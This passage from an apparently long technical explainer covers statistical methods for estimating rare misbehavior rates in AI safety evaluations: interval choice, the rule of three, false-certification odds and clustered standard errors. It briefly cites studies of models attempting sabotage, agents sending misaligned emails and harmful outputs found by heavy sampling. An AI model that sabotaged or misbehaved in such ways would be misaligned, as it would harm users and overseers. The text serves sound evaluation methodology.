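The difference between the intervals for that single run also causes the Wilson interval's main weakness. With one misbehaving run in 50, its lower limit is 0.354%. If the true rate is slightly lower, at 0.35%, the interval misses it whenever any run misbehaves. The interval contains the true rate only when no runs misbehave, which happens 84% of the time.

The normal approximation causes this low coverage. If the true rate is 0.35%, an observed rate of 2% is 1.98 standard errors too high, so the result counts as rare and the test rejects 0.35%. But a model with that rate would misbehave at least once in 16% of experiments, because the binomial distribution is skewed at such low rates and has a much heavier upper tail than the normal curve. If the true rate is 0.36% instead, the interval for one misbehaving run contains it, and coverage jumps to 98.6%.

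Adding runs moves this weak spot closer to zero but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues found that coverage at a true rate of 0.1765/n approaches 83.8% as n grows. This rate is 0.353% for 50 runs and 0.035% for 500. They suggest replacing the lower limit for one misbehaving run with 0.051/n, which is 0.1% for 50 runs, and making similar changes for two or three. With these changes, coverage for 50 runs at a true rate of 0.35% is 98.7%.

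The table below gives the coverage of each method for 50 runs, calculated directly from the binomial formula and without repairs.

| True rate | Wilson | Agresti-Coull | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 83.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 83.9% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 91.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| 2% | 92.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
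| 10% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 94.2% |

The Jeffreys interval also has low coverage when the true rate is near 5%. Its upper limit is 4.9% when no run misbehaves, so it misses a true rate of 5% in the 8% of experiments that find no misbehavior. Brown and colleagues fix this by using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit when the count is zero, which would raise the coverage at 5% to 96.2%.

When the Wilson interval misses at true rates of 0.35%, 1% and 2%, it always lies above the true rate. This makes the model look worse than it is, which is the safer error for a release decision. For true rates up to 20%, the Wilson interval from 50 runs lies entirely below the true rate at most 3% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. The Jeffreys interval can fall below the true rate more often. With a true rate of 9%, one or no runs misbehave in 5.3% of experiments, and the Jeffreys upper limit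 is below 9% in all of them. A developer may find the short Jeffreys interval for 1 in 50 attractive, but it is short because its upper limit is low, which also causes these misses.

In Anglin's simulations, all the methods except the Wald interval performed well. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the stated 95%, and its lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true proportion of 95%. Agresti-Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. Clopper-Pearson coverage was almost always at least 95%, which the method guarantees, so any shortfall was simulation noise. Anglin considers all three reasonable and prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple and its coverage rarely falls short.

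These simulations, however, went no lower than the equivalent of a 5% misbehavior rate, so they did not cover the Wilson interval's drop to 84% coverage, which for 50 runs happens at a rate below 0.5%. Thulin examined true rates from 1% to 99%. With 250 observations, the lowest coverage was about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. Even with 2,000 observations, neither the Jeffreys nor the Wilson interval stayed above 94% across the whole range. These results support Anglin's preference for Agresti-Coull at lower rates too, because the interval's extra width compensates for the errors of the normal approximation.

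### Should 95% be an average or a minimum?

Much of the statistical literature favors approximate methods. Agresti and Coull argued in the title of their 1998 paper that approximate is better than "exact". In their comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, they chose the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own shortcut for elementary teaching. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples up to 40 and Agresti-Coull for larger ones, and call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". McGrath and Burke, who studied rates down to one in a million, also found that Wilson performed best overall, but that the methods differ much less once the sample is large enough to estimate a rare event's rate with reasonable precision.

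For language model evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson are both easy to compute, since the Python library SciPy can produce either in one line of code.

These recommendations depend on what 95% should mean. Because coverage varies with the true rate, 95% can be either the average coverage over all rates or the minimum coverage at any rate. Supporters of the average say that the minimum often occurs at an uninteresting rate close to 0 or 1, and that widening every interval to raise coverage there is not worthwhile. Many other statistical methods, including the bootstrap, also aim only for approximate coverage.

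Not everyone accepted this in 2001. George Casella, who also commented on Brown and colleagues' paper, was uncomfortable with teaching an interval whose coverage can fall below its stated level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as being as bad as too little. They asked whether anyone would choose a fortune teller who falls short of the advertised accuracy over one who exceeds it.

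The argument for judging an interval by its average coverage is much weaker for safety evaluations. Tests for rare misbehavior are meant to measure rates close to zero, which are uninteresting in an opinion poll, and an average over all rates from 0 to 1 gives those rates little weight. Thulin similarly concedes that low coverage near the boundaries matters little unless those are the rates one wants to estimate.

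However, Thulin notes that an exact method is most attractive when the binomial distribution truly describes the data, and that a method with the right coverage on average is more reasonable when the model is known to be imperfect. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee depends on the binomial assumptions. If the runs come from a handful of scenarios, or the judge makes mistakes, the actual coverage of this "exact" method can be far below 95%. Accounting for shared scenarios therefore matters more than the difference between 92% and 95% coverage.

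Some other exact methods give shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson because they require only that the two tails together stay below 5%, rather than each below 2.5%. Corcoran and Mehta compared one of these, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, with the approximate methods for a sample of 25. At true rates below 10%, it was shorter on average than the Wilson interval and its coverage never fell below 95%, so guaranteed coverage doesn't always require a wider interval.

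However, the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval can extend outside the 95% one for the same data, which would be hard to explain in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Other short exact methods sometimes produce two separate ranges. Thulin prefers Clopper-Pearson partly because it avoids these problems. Shorter 95% intervals can also miss the true rate on one side more than 2.5% of the time, so they don't offer the same protection to a reader who only cares about the upper limit.

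### One-sided and two-sided limits

For a release decision, an upper limit is enough. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% upper limit allows a 5% chance of error at the top and sets no lower limit, so it is closer to the observed rate than the upper end of the two-sided interval. For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is the misbehavior rate at which the chance of seeing two or fewer such runs is 5%. That rate is 12.1%, compared with 13.7% for the upper end of the two-sided interval.

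The one-sided 95% limit equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit. An evaluator with a one-sided limit of 12.1% can correctly write "the rate is below 12.1% with 95% confidence", but comparing that figure with the upper end of someone else's two-sided 95% interval is misleading. Evaluators should state which kind of limit they are using. They should also choose it before seeing the results, because the stated confidence level no longer holds if they switch to a one-sided limit after the two-sided one comes out slightly too high.

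The Wilson interval is a poor choice for one-sided limits. A two-sided Wilson interval misses too often on one side and less often than allowed on the other, so the errors partly offset each other. With a one-sided limit, nothing offsets the error. For 2 in 50, replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 11.4%. But a model with that rate would misbehave in two or fewer of 50 runs in 6.5% of experiments, more than the intended 5%. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wilson limit out of the comparison because of its "very poor performance".

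### Matching the interval to the decision

The two-sided Wilson interval is a sensible default for a misbehavior rate in a table or chart, where readers want a general idea of the uncertainty. It has a simple formula, never leaves the range from 0% to 100%, and is usually a little shorter than the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its main failure is overstating the misbehavior when the rate is extremely low. The Agresti-Coull interval is a good substitute for calculations by hand.

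When a developer claims that a rate is below some threshold, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is the better choice. Such a claim needs a known maximum chance of being wrong to be useful, and the method provides one under the binomial assumptions. Suppose a company requires a misbehavior rate below 5% and sees 5 misbehaving runs in 200, an observed rate of 2.5%. The upper end of the two-sided Wald interval is 4.7%, so the model would pass. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 5.2%, so the model would fail, and the company would have to run more tests or accept a higher threshold. More tests take computing time, but an unjustified pass could put an unsafe model into use.

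The lower limit matters when someone claims that a behavior is not extremely rare. If one run in 50 misbehaves, the lower limit is 0.5% for the uniform-prior interval, 0.35% for Wilson, and 0.05%, or one run in 2,000, for Clopper-Pearson. A critic who wants to show that a model's misbehavior rate is at least one in 300 should not rely on the Wilson limit, because a model with a slightly lower rate would still misbehave at least once in about one of every six experiments of 50 runs.

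Credible intervals are most useful when a decision depends on a probability, for example when a company weighs the chance that the rate exceeds 5% against the cost of delaying a release. Evaluators should then justify their prior and show how the answer changes under a different one. If they only want an interval with good coverage for a single rate, they have little reason to prefer a credible interval, because a uniform prior gives nearly the same result as Wilson.

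Whichever method evaluators choose, they should publish both the number of misbehaving runs and the total number of runs, because readers can't calculate a different interval from a percentage alone.

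## What can be claimed when no run misbehaved?

Some evaluations find no misbehavior at all, as AISI's search for sabotage did. A model with misbehavior rate p gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as the rate rises. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

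This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which has a simple formula here because "zero or fewer" misbehaving runs is a single outcome. For 0 misbehaving runs in 50, it is 5.8%. The two-sided limit uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which gives 7.1%.

For small rates, the one-sided limit is about 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

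| Clean runs | One-sided 95% limit | Rule of three | Two-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% |

Ten times as many clean runs give an upper limit about ten times lower. How low the limit needs to be depends on the question. McGrath and Burke consider the intervals for 0 in 100 far too wide for estimating the order of magnitude of a rare event's rate, but perfectly adequate for checking that the rate is below 10%.

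*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that none of the other popular non-Bayesian methods leads to the rule of three. For example, when none of 50 runs misbehaved, the one-sided Wilson limit is 5.1%, compared with 6% from the rule of three.

An evaluator who plans a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided limit whenever the count is zero can guarantee only 92.5% coverage. The interval may fall below the true rate in up to 5% of experiments and above it in up to 2.5%.

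### How often would a worse model pass?

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known misbehavior rate never misbehaves in a set of runs. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) and calculates it for test sets of various sizes, counting each prompt as one run. The table below gives some of Kaur's figures, with a column added for 50 runs.

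| True rate | 50 runs | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59.4% chance of giving none on AdvBench. A test set would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and none of the eight sets Kaur reviewed is that large. For a model with a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many or nearly that many.

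The 59.4% is the probability of a clean result given the rate, not the probability of the rate given a clean result.

### When is a clean result strong evidence?

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by how far it should shift the odds between two possible rates, a worrying one (p) and an acceptable one. In the main examples the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

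Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds on the worrying rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a Λ of 1 favors neither rate.

Suppose a misbehavior rate of 1% would be worrying and 0.5% would be acceptable, and a model doesn't misbehave on any of 520 prompts. That result has a probability of 0.5% at the worrying rate and 7.4% at the acceptable one, a ratio of 0.07. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities are 59.4% and 77.1%, and the ratio is 0.77. The same reader would lower the probability of the worrying rate only from 50% to 44%, because a model with either rate would probably complete all 520 prompts without misbehaving.

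Solving for n gives the number of clean runs needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

n ≈ −ln τ/(p/2)

For a tenfold shift in the odds (τ = 0.1), this is about 4.6/p. Kaur's exact figures are 458 prompts for a worrying rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. By the same formula, fifty clean runs shift the odds tenfold only if the worrying rate is at least 8.6%, and twofold only if it is at least 2.7%.

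Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense only if the odds on the worrying rate are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds were even before the test, this requires a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts for a worrying rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1%. If the odds were 1 to 10 before the test, a ratio of 0.1 would be enough.

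If no test can exceed 100,000 prompts, even a twofold shift is impossible for worrying rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but it depends on the prompt limit. That limit looks reasonable for now, since even the very large sample that Järviniemi and colleagues collected averaged well under 100,000 runs per model. The 1-in-72,000 threshold also depends on the acceptable rate. Distinguishing a 1% rate from one near zero takes about half as many clean runs as distinguishing it from 0.5%.

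Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. This comparison therefore doesn't show that passing a test can outweigh failing it. Kaur acknowledges that a single harmful output favors the lower rate when the worrying rate (1% in this example) is above about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a harmful output that favors the worrying rate only if that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the single harmful output carries more evidence.

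### What Kaur's calculation assumes

All these figures assume the runs are independent. If runs share prompts or templates, seeing no misbehavior is more likely at any given average rate, so it is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

The calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule. The misbehavior rate is the rate at which runs meet the judge's criteria, so a stricter judge who also counts borderline answers measures a different and higher rate. This change can move a behavior from below Kaur's line to above it without any extra runs. If no run misbehaves under the stricter criteria, the result supports a claim about the broader category that includes borderline answers, and evaluators should describe it that way.

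Tests that search harder for misbehavior can also provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 prompts without misbehavior when the worrying rate is 0.1%. But if the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns raise the odds less than eightfold. Kaur invented these success rates, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

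The unit of counting also changes. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. Treating the messages as independent runs would make finding no misbehavior look like far stronger evidence than it is.

### How much the prior matters

If no run misbehaved, the choice of prior matters more than usual in a Bayesian calculation, because the only misbehaving runs counted are those the prior adds. The uniform prior adds one, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. After 50 clean runs, the rate is below 5.7% with 95% probability under the uniform prior, and below 3.8% under the Jeffreys prior.

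The Jeffreys limit remains about a third lower with more data. After 1,000 clean runs, the two limits are 0.19% and 0.30%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that similar priors with even smaller additions can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. For example, adding a tenth of a misbehaving run and a tenth of a clean one gives a limit of 1.2% after 50 clean runs. They conclude that none of these priors is really neutral when the count is zero.

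If an evaluator must choose a conventional prior, the uniform one is safer. Tuyl and colleagues prefer it in their 2009 paper, and its limit nearly equals the Clopper-Pearson limit.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to use real prior knowledge. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior that has the old agent's risk, 0.15%, as its average and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

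That prior assumes much more than it appears to. The beta distribution that fits those two judgments also gives a probability of about two-thirds that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received it. Few doctors would have agreed to that if asked directly. An evaluator who bases a prior on an earlier model's misbehavior rate could make the same mistake, and should check what the fitted distribution implies about very low rates.

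Some statisticians assign part of the prior probability to a rate of exactly zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace the idea to Harold Jeffreys, more than a century ago, and propose a new version. In a simple version of the idea, half the prior probability goes to zero and the other half is spread uniformly over all possible rates. Fifty clean runs then raise the probability that the model never misbehaves from 50% to 98%. This prior may suit a law of nature, but it is hard to defend for a language model that draws its tokens at random, because almost any output has a nonzero probability.

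Researchers can avoid priors altogether. Commenting on the paper by Winkler and colleagues in *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Eddings noted that the one-sided 95% limit has a simple interpretation in terms of likelihood, since a clean result is exactly one-twentieth as probable if the true rate equals the limit as it is if the true rate is zero. Winkler replied that people usually have to make decisions, which require a probability, and that researchers should therefore publish results under several reasonable priors. For an evaluation with no misbehaving runs, the exact limit is the best headline figure because readers can check it without agreeing on a prior.

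### From an upper limit to events in deployment

Multiplying the upper limit on the misbehavior rate by the number of times people will use the model gives an upper limit on the expected number of misbehaviors. If people use the model a million times a day under conditions like the test's, 50 clean runs are consistent with up to 58,000 misbehaviors a day, and 3,000 clean runs are consistent with up to about 1,000. Getting the limit down to one a day would take about three million clean runs.

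An expected number is an average, and actual counts vary around it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which produce one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 63%.

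For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't mean that another n runs will contain at most three misbehaviors. If the true rate were 3/n, a second batch of n runs would contain more than three about 35% of the time. That chance is smaller when averaged over the rates that remain plausible after a first batch with no misbehavior. Tuyl and colleagues put the confidence in "at most three" at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

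Adding up limits for several behaviors has the opposite problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Suppose an evaluator tests for ten kinds of misbehavior with 50 separate runs each and finds none. The ten limits of 5.8% add up to 58%, but the correct 95% limit for the total is about 6%. If the ten rates totaled much more than that, at least one of the 500 runs would very probably have misbehaved.

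Using an upper limit in a later calculation can also make a risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues calculate a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder if they use the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance if they use the lower average rate implied by their own prior. Likewise, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a judge will underestimate the chance that a flagged run really misbehaved.

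The multiplication also assumes that the average rate in deployment equals the average rate in the test, which requires a similar mix of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this assumption explicitly, but let each query have its own probability pᵢ of producing the behavior. If people send n queries once each, the chance of at least one occurrence is

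1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few risky queries can account for most of the chance of misbehavior, and a small test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of misbehavior for each test query, even if its sampled answers were harmless, and use the ten highest estimates to predict the probability for the riskiest query in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are rough, but they use information about each query's risk that is missing from a count of zero.

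Angell and colleagues measured how much misbehavior a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one. Some of these may be the judge's errors, because even one false alarm per 10,000 answers would flag most requests that never produced a harmful answer.

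Such large samples take a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary runs would usually produce no harmful answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one wording of a request. When they reworded requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude, so even thousands of clean runs on one wording may reveal little about the probability on another.

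## What changes when runs share a prompt or scenario?

Evaluators usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose a team writes 10 scenarios and runs a model 10 times in each. The model misbehaves in 8 runs of one scenario, in 4 runs of another, and in none of the other eight. The overall misbehavior rate is 12 out of 100 runs, or 12%.

The binomial formula assumes that all 100 runs had the same chance of misbehavior. If that chance were 12%, a scenario with eight or more misbehaving runs would turn up about once in 65,000 such experiments, so the scenarios clearly differ. The result depends heavily on which scenarios the team happened to write. The rate would have been 4 in 90 (4.4%) without the worst scenario, and 20 in 110 (18.2%) with a second one just like it. More runs of the same ten scenarios can't reveal this uncertainty, because they don't show how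 the model behaves in other scenarios.

### Intra-cluster correlation and effective sample size

Runs that share a scenario form a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes of two runs from the same cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When each scenario has the same number of runs,

ρ = (q − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the overall misbehavior rate and q is the chance that a run misbehaves if another run of the same scenario did. In the example, 8 of the 12 misbehaving runs come from the worst scenario, where 7 of the other 9 runs also misbehaved. The other 4 come from a scenario where 3 of the other 9 did. So q is (8/12 × 7/9) + (4/12 × 3/9), or 63%, and ρ is (0.63 − 0.12)/0.88 = 0.58.

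The design effect is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate (the variance is the square of the standard error). For m runs per scenario, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The variance of a sum of m results is the sum of their m individual variances plus a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Each covariance is ρ times a single variance, so the total is m + m(m − 1)ρ times a single variance. For independent runs it would be m times a single variance, and dividing the first total by the second gives the formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

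With 10 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.58, the design effect is 6.2. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, so these 100 runs estimate the rate about as precisely as 16 independent runs would.

Even a weak correlation matters if the clusters are large. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for 10 runs per cluster and 3.4 for 25. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent runs. A better option is a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own misbehavior rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

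Clustering also makes a result of no misbehavior weaker evidence that the rate is low. If a fifth of all possible scenarios make a model misbehave 60% of the time and the rest never do, the average rate is again 12%. Ten randomly chosen scenarios with ten runs each would then show no misbehavior about 11% of the time, because all ten scenarios would sometimes come from the harmless majority. A hundred independent runs at a 12% rate would show none in about one of every 356,000 experiments.

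### The clustered standard error

The clustered standard error allows for correlation within scenarios without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. For a misbehavior rate, it is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (k_c − m_c × p̂)²]

Here m_c is the number of runs in scenario c, k_c is the number of those that misbehaved, p̂ is the overall observed rate and n is the total number of runs. The product m_c × p̂ is the number of misbehaving runs the scenario would have had at the overall rate. The formula squares the difference between k_c and that number for each scenario, then adds up the squares. The square root of the sum estimates the error in the total count, and dividing by n converts it to an error in the rate.

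| Scenario | Misbehaving runs | Expected at 12% | Difference | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 8 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 46.24 |
| Second worst | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 |

The squares add up to 65.6 when the last row is counted eight times. The square root is 8.1, and dividing by 100 runs gives a standard error of 8.1 percentage points. The naive formula, √(0.12 × 0.88/100), gives 3.2 points. The worst scenario contributes 70% of the sum of squares.

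Many programs also multiply the result by √[C/(C − 1)], where C is the number of scenarios. This corrects for the differences being slightly too small, because they are measured from an observed rate calculated from the same scenarios. With ten scenarios, the factor is 1.05 and raises the standard error to 8.5 points.

Miller writes this formula as the naive variance plus a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. A pair increases the variance if both results are on the same side of the average and decreases it if they are on opposite sides. Miller describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" between two extremes. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the naive standard error remains. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

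In the example, the Wald interval is 5.6% to 18.4% with the naive standard error and −4% to 28% with the clustered one. The clustered interval includes negative rates, and ten scenarios are too few for the 1.96 multiplier to be reliable.

The clustered formula also works badly when misbehavior is very rare. Suppose an evaluator does 10 runs in each of five scenarios, and 2 of the 50 runs misbehave. If both come from the same scenario, the estimated design effect is 1.7. If they come from different scenarios, it is 0.6, as if clustering had made the estimate more precise. Because moving one misbehaving run to another scenario changes the estimate this much, evaluators with counts this low should take ρ from similar tests or show the result for several plausible values.

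The bootstrap can handle clusters too, if it resamples whole scenarios instead of single runs. *Fig* (2026), which searches automatically for misbehavior in groups of AI agents, resamples scenarios 10,000 times, keeping all the models and trials for each scenario together. Its average rate of attempted misbehavior across six kinds of behavior is 45.2%, with an interval from 40.5% to 49.7%. A bootstrap that resamples single runs ignores the clustering, as the naive formula does. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), an analysis of which people language models mention, intervals for the kinds of sources cited were about a third too narrow when the bootstrap resampled single responses instead of whole prompts.

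### These ten scenarios, or others like them?

The right standard error depends on what the team wants to know. It may want to know how often the model misbehaves in these ten scenarios, or how often it would misbehave in scenarios of this kind, of which the ten are examples.

If the estimate covers only these ten scenarios, its only sampling error comes from randomness in the runs. The scenario where the model misbehaved in 8 of 10 runs has an estimated variance of 0.8 × 0.2/9, or 0.018, and the one with 4 of 10 has 0.4 × 0.6/9, or 0.027. (Dividing by 9 instead of 10 corrects for having estimated each rate from the same runs.) The other eight scenarios had no misbehavior, so their estimated variance is zero. The variances sum to 0.044. Taking the square root gives 0.21, and dividing by the ten scenarios gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

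For the wider population of scenarios, the standard error is the clustered one, 8.1 or 8.5 points. The naive figure of 3.2 points lies between the two and answers neither question. This is easiest to see by splitting the variance of a single run:

p̂(1 − p̂) = average of p̂_c(1 − p̂_c) + variance of p̂_c

where p̂_c is the observed rate in scenario c. In the example, 0.1056 = 0.0400 + 0.0656. The 0.0400 comes from randomness within scenarios, and the 0.0656 from differences between them. The naive formula divides the whole amount by 100. But a team interested only in these ten scenarios should leave out the differences between them, and a team interested in all such scenarios should divide those differences by 10, because it has seen only ten scenarios. The naive formula would be right if the team had run 100 different scenarios once each.

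The standard error of 2.1 points is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the eight clean scenarios can never produce misbehavior. If each had a true rate of 2%, all 80 of their runs would still be clean 20% of the time, and the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) draws the same distinction between a fixed benchmark and a population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, choosing each task's success rate at random between 0% and 100%. The average success rate was 48%. The standard error for the population of tasks was 7.3 points, while treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, about 2.9 times too small. Counting just the randomness within the 20 tasks gave 2.0 points.

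The gap also appears in real data. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks, where it succeeded 53.4% of the time with a standard error of 3.3 points. Their other measures require at least 20 runs per task, or 2,080 runs in total, so the naive formula would have given a standard error of 1.1 points or less.

### When are scenarios a sample?

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, the economists Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that, for a simple average, the need to adjust depends on how the researcher chose the observations. They reject the common view that correlation within clusters is itself a reason to adjust. They also call it a misconception that researchers should always use the clustered standard error because it is more cautious.

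In a 2017 draft of the same paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and repeatedly drew 1% of the units at random. Each sample included units from every cluster. Ordinary 95% intervals for the average effect of a treatment contained the true value 95% of the time, but clustered intervals contained it every time, because their standard errors were about seven times too large. If the population had contained 1,000 clusters and the researchers had drawn only 100 of them, the clustered standard error would have been correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so researchers can't use them to test whether clustering is needed. They have to know whether the population of interest contains clusters they haven't seen.

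The same reasoning applies to scenarios. If a company keeps a fixed list of ten scenarios that every new model must pass, and wants to know only about those ten, they are the whole population and the standard error of 2.1 points is correct. If it drew the ten at random from a library of several thousand, the clustered standard error is correct. If each run drew its own scenario at random from that library, the naive formula would be correct, even if a few runs happened to draw the same one.

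Some cases fall between full adjustment and none, and Abadie and colleagues criticize the habit of considering only those two options. Suppose the team drew its ten scenarios at random from a list of 20. Because it has seen half the list, it can halve the part of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios, which gives a standard error of about 6.2 points for the average over all 20.

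Most scenarios in propensity evaluations fit none of these descriptions, because nobody drew them from a list. Miller handles this by assuming that the questions in a test come from a hypothetical, infinite population. Milletarì and Kundu make a similar assumption but stress that it may be false. They note that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In an extreme case, Järviniemi and colleagues reworked scenarios until a model misbehaved. Such scenarios resemble a sample of those that provoke misbehavior, so their average doesn't estimate the misbehavior rate in ordinary use, even with a clustered standard error.

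For handwritten scenarios, the clustered standard error is still worth reporting because it indicates how much the average might have changed if the same people had written another ten scenarios in the same way. That is a weaker claim than one about deployment, but closer to what most readers want than a claim about ten particular prompts. Evaluators should also publish the count for each scenario so readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

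A cluster can be something other than a single scenario. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies emails between AI agents competing in business. It computes a bootstrap interval for the share of misaligned emails by resampling whole competitions, because emails from the same competition are related. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, treats all programming tasks from the same code repository as one cluster, because an agent tends to succeed or fail at them together. By the same logic, a team that writes five templates and fills each with 20 different names has five clusters, not 100.

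### How large is the effect in practice?

In 2024, Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with related questions. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM repeats each mathematics question in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.10 to 3.05 times the naive one.

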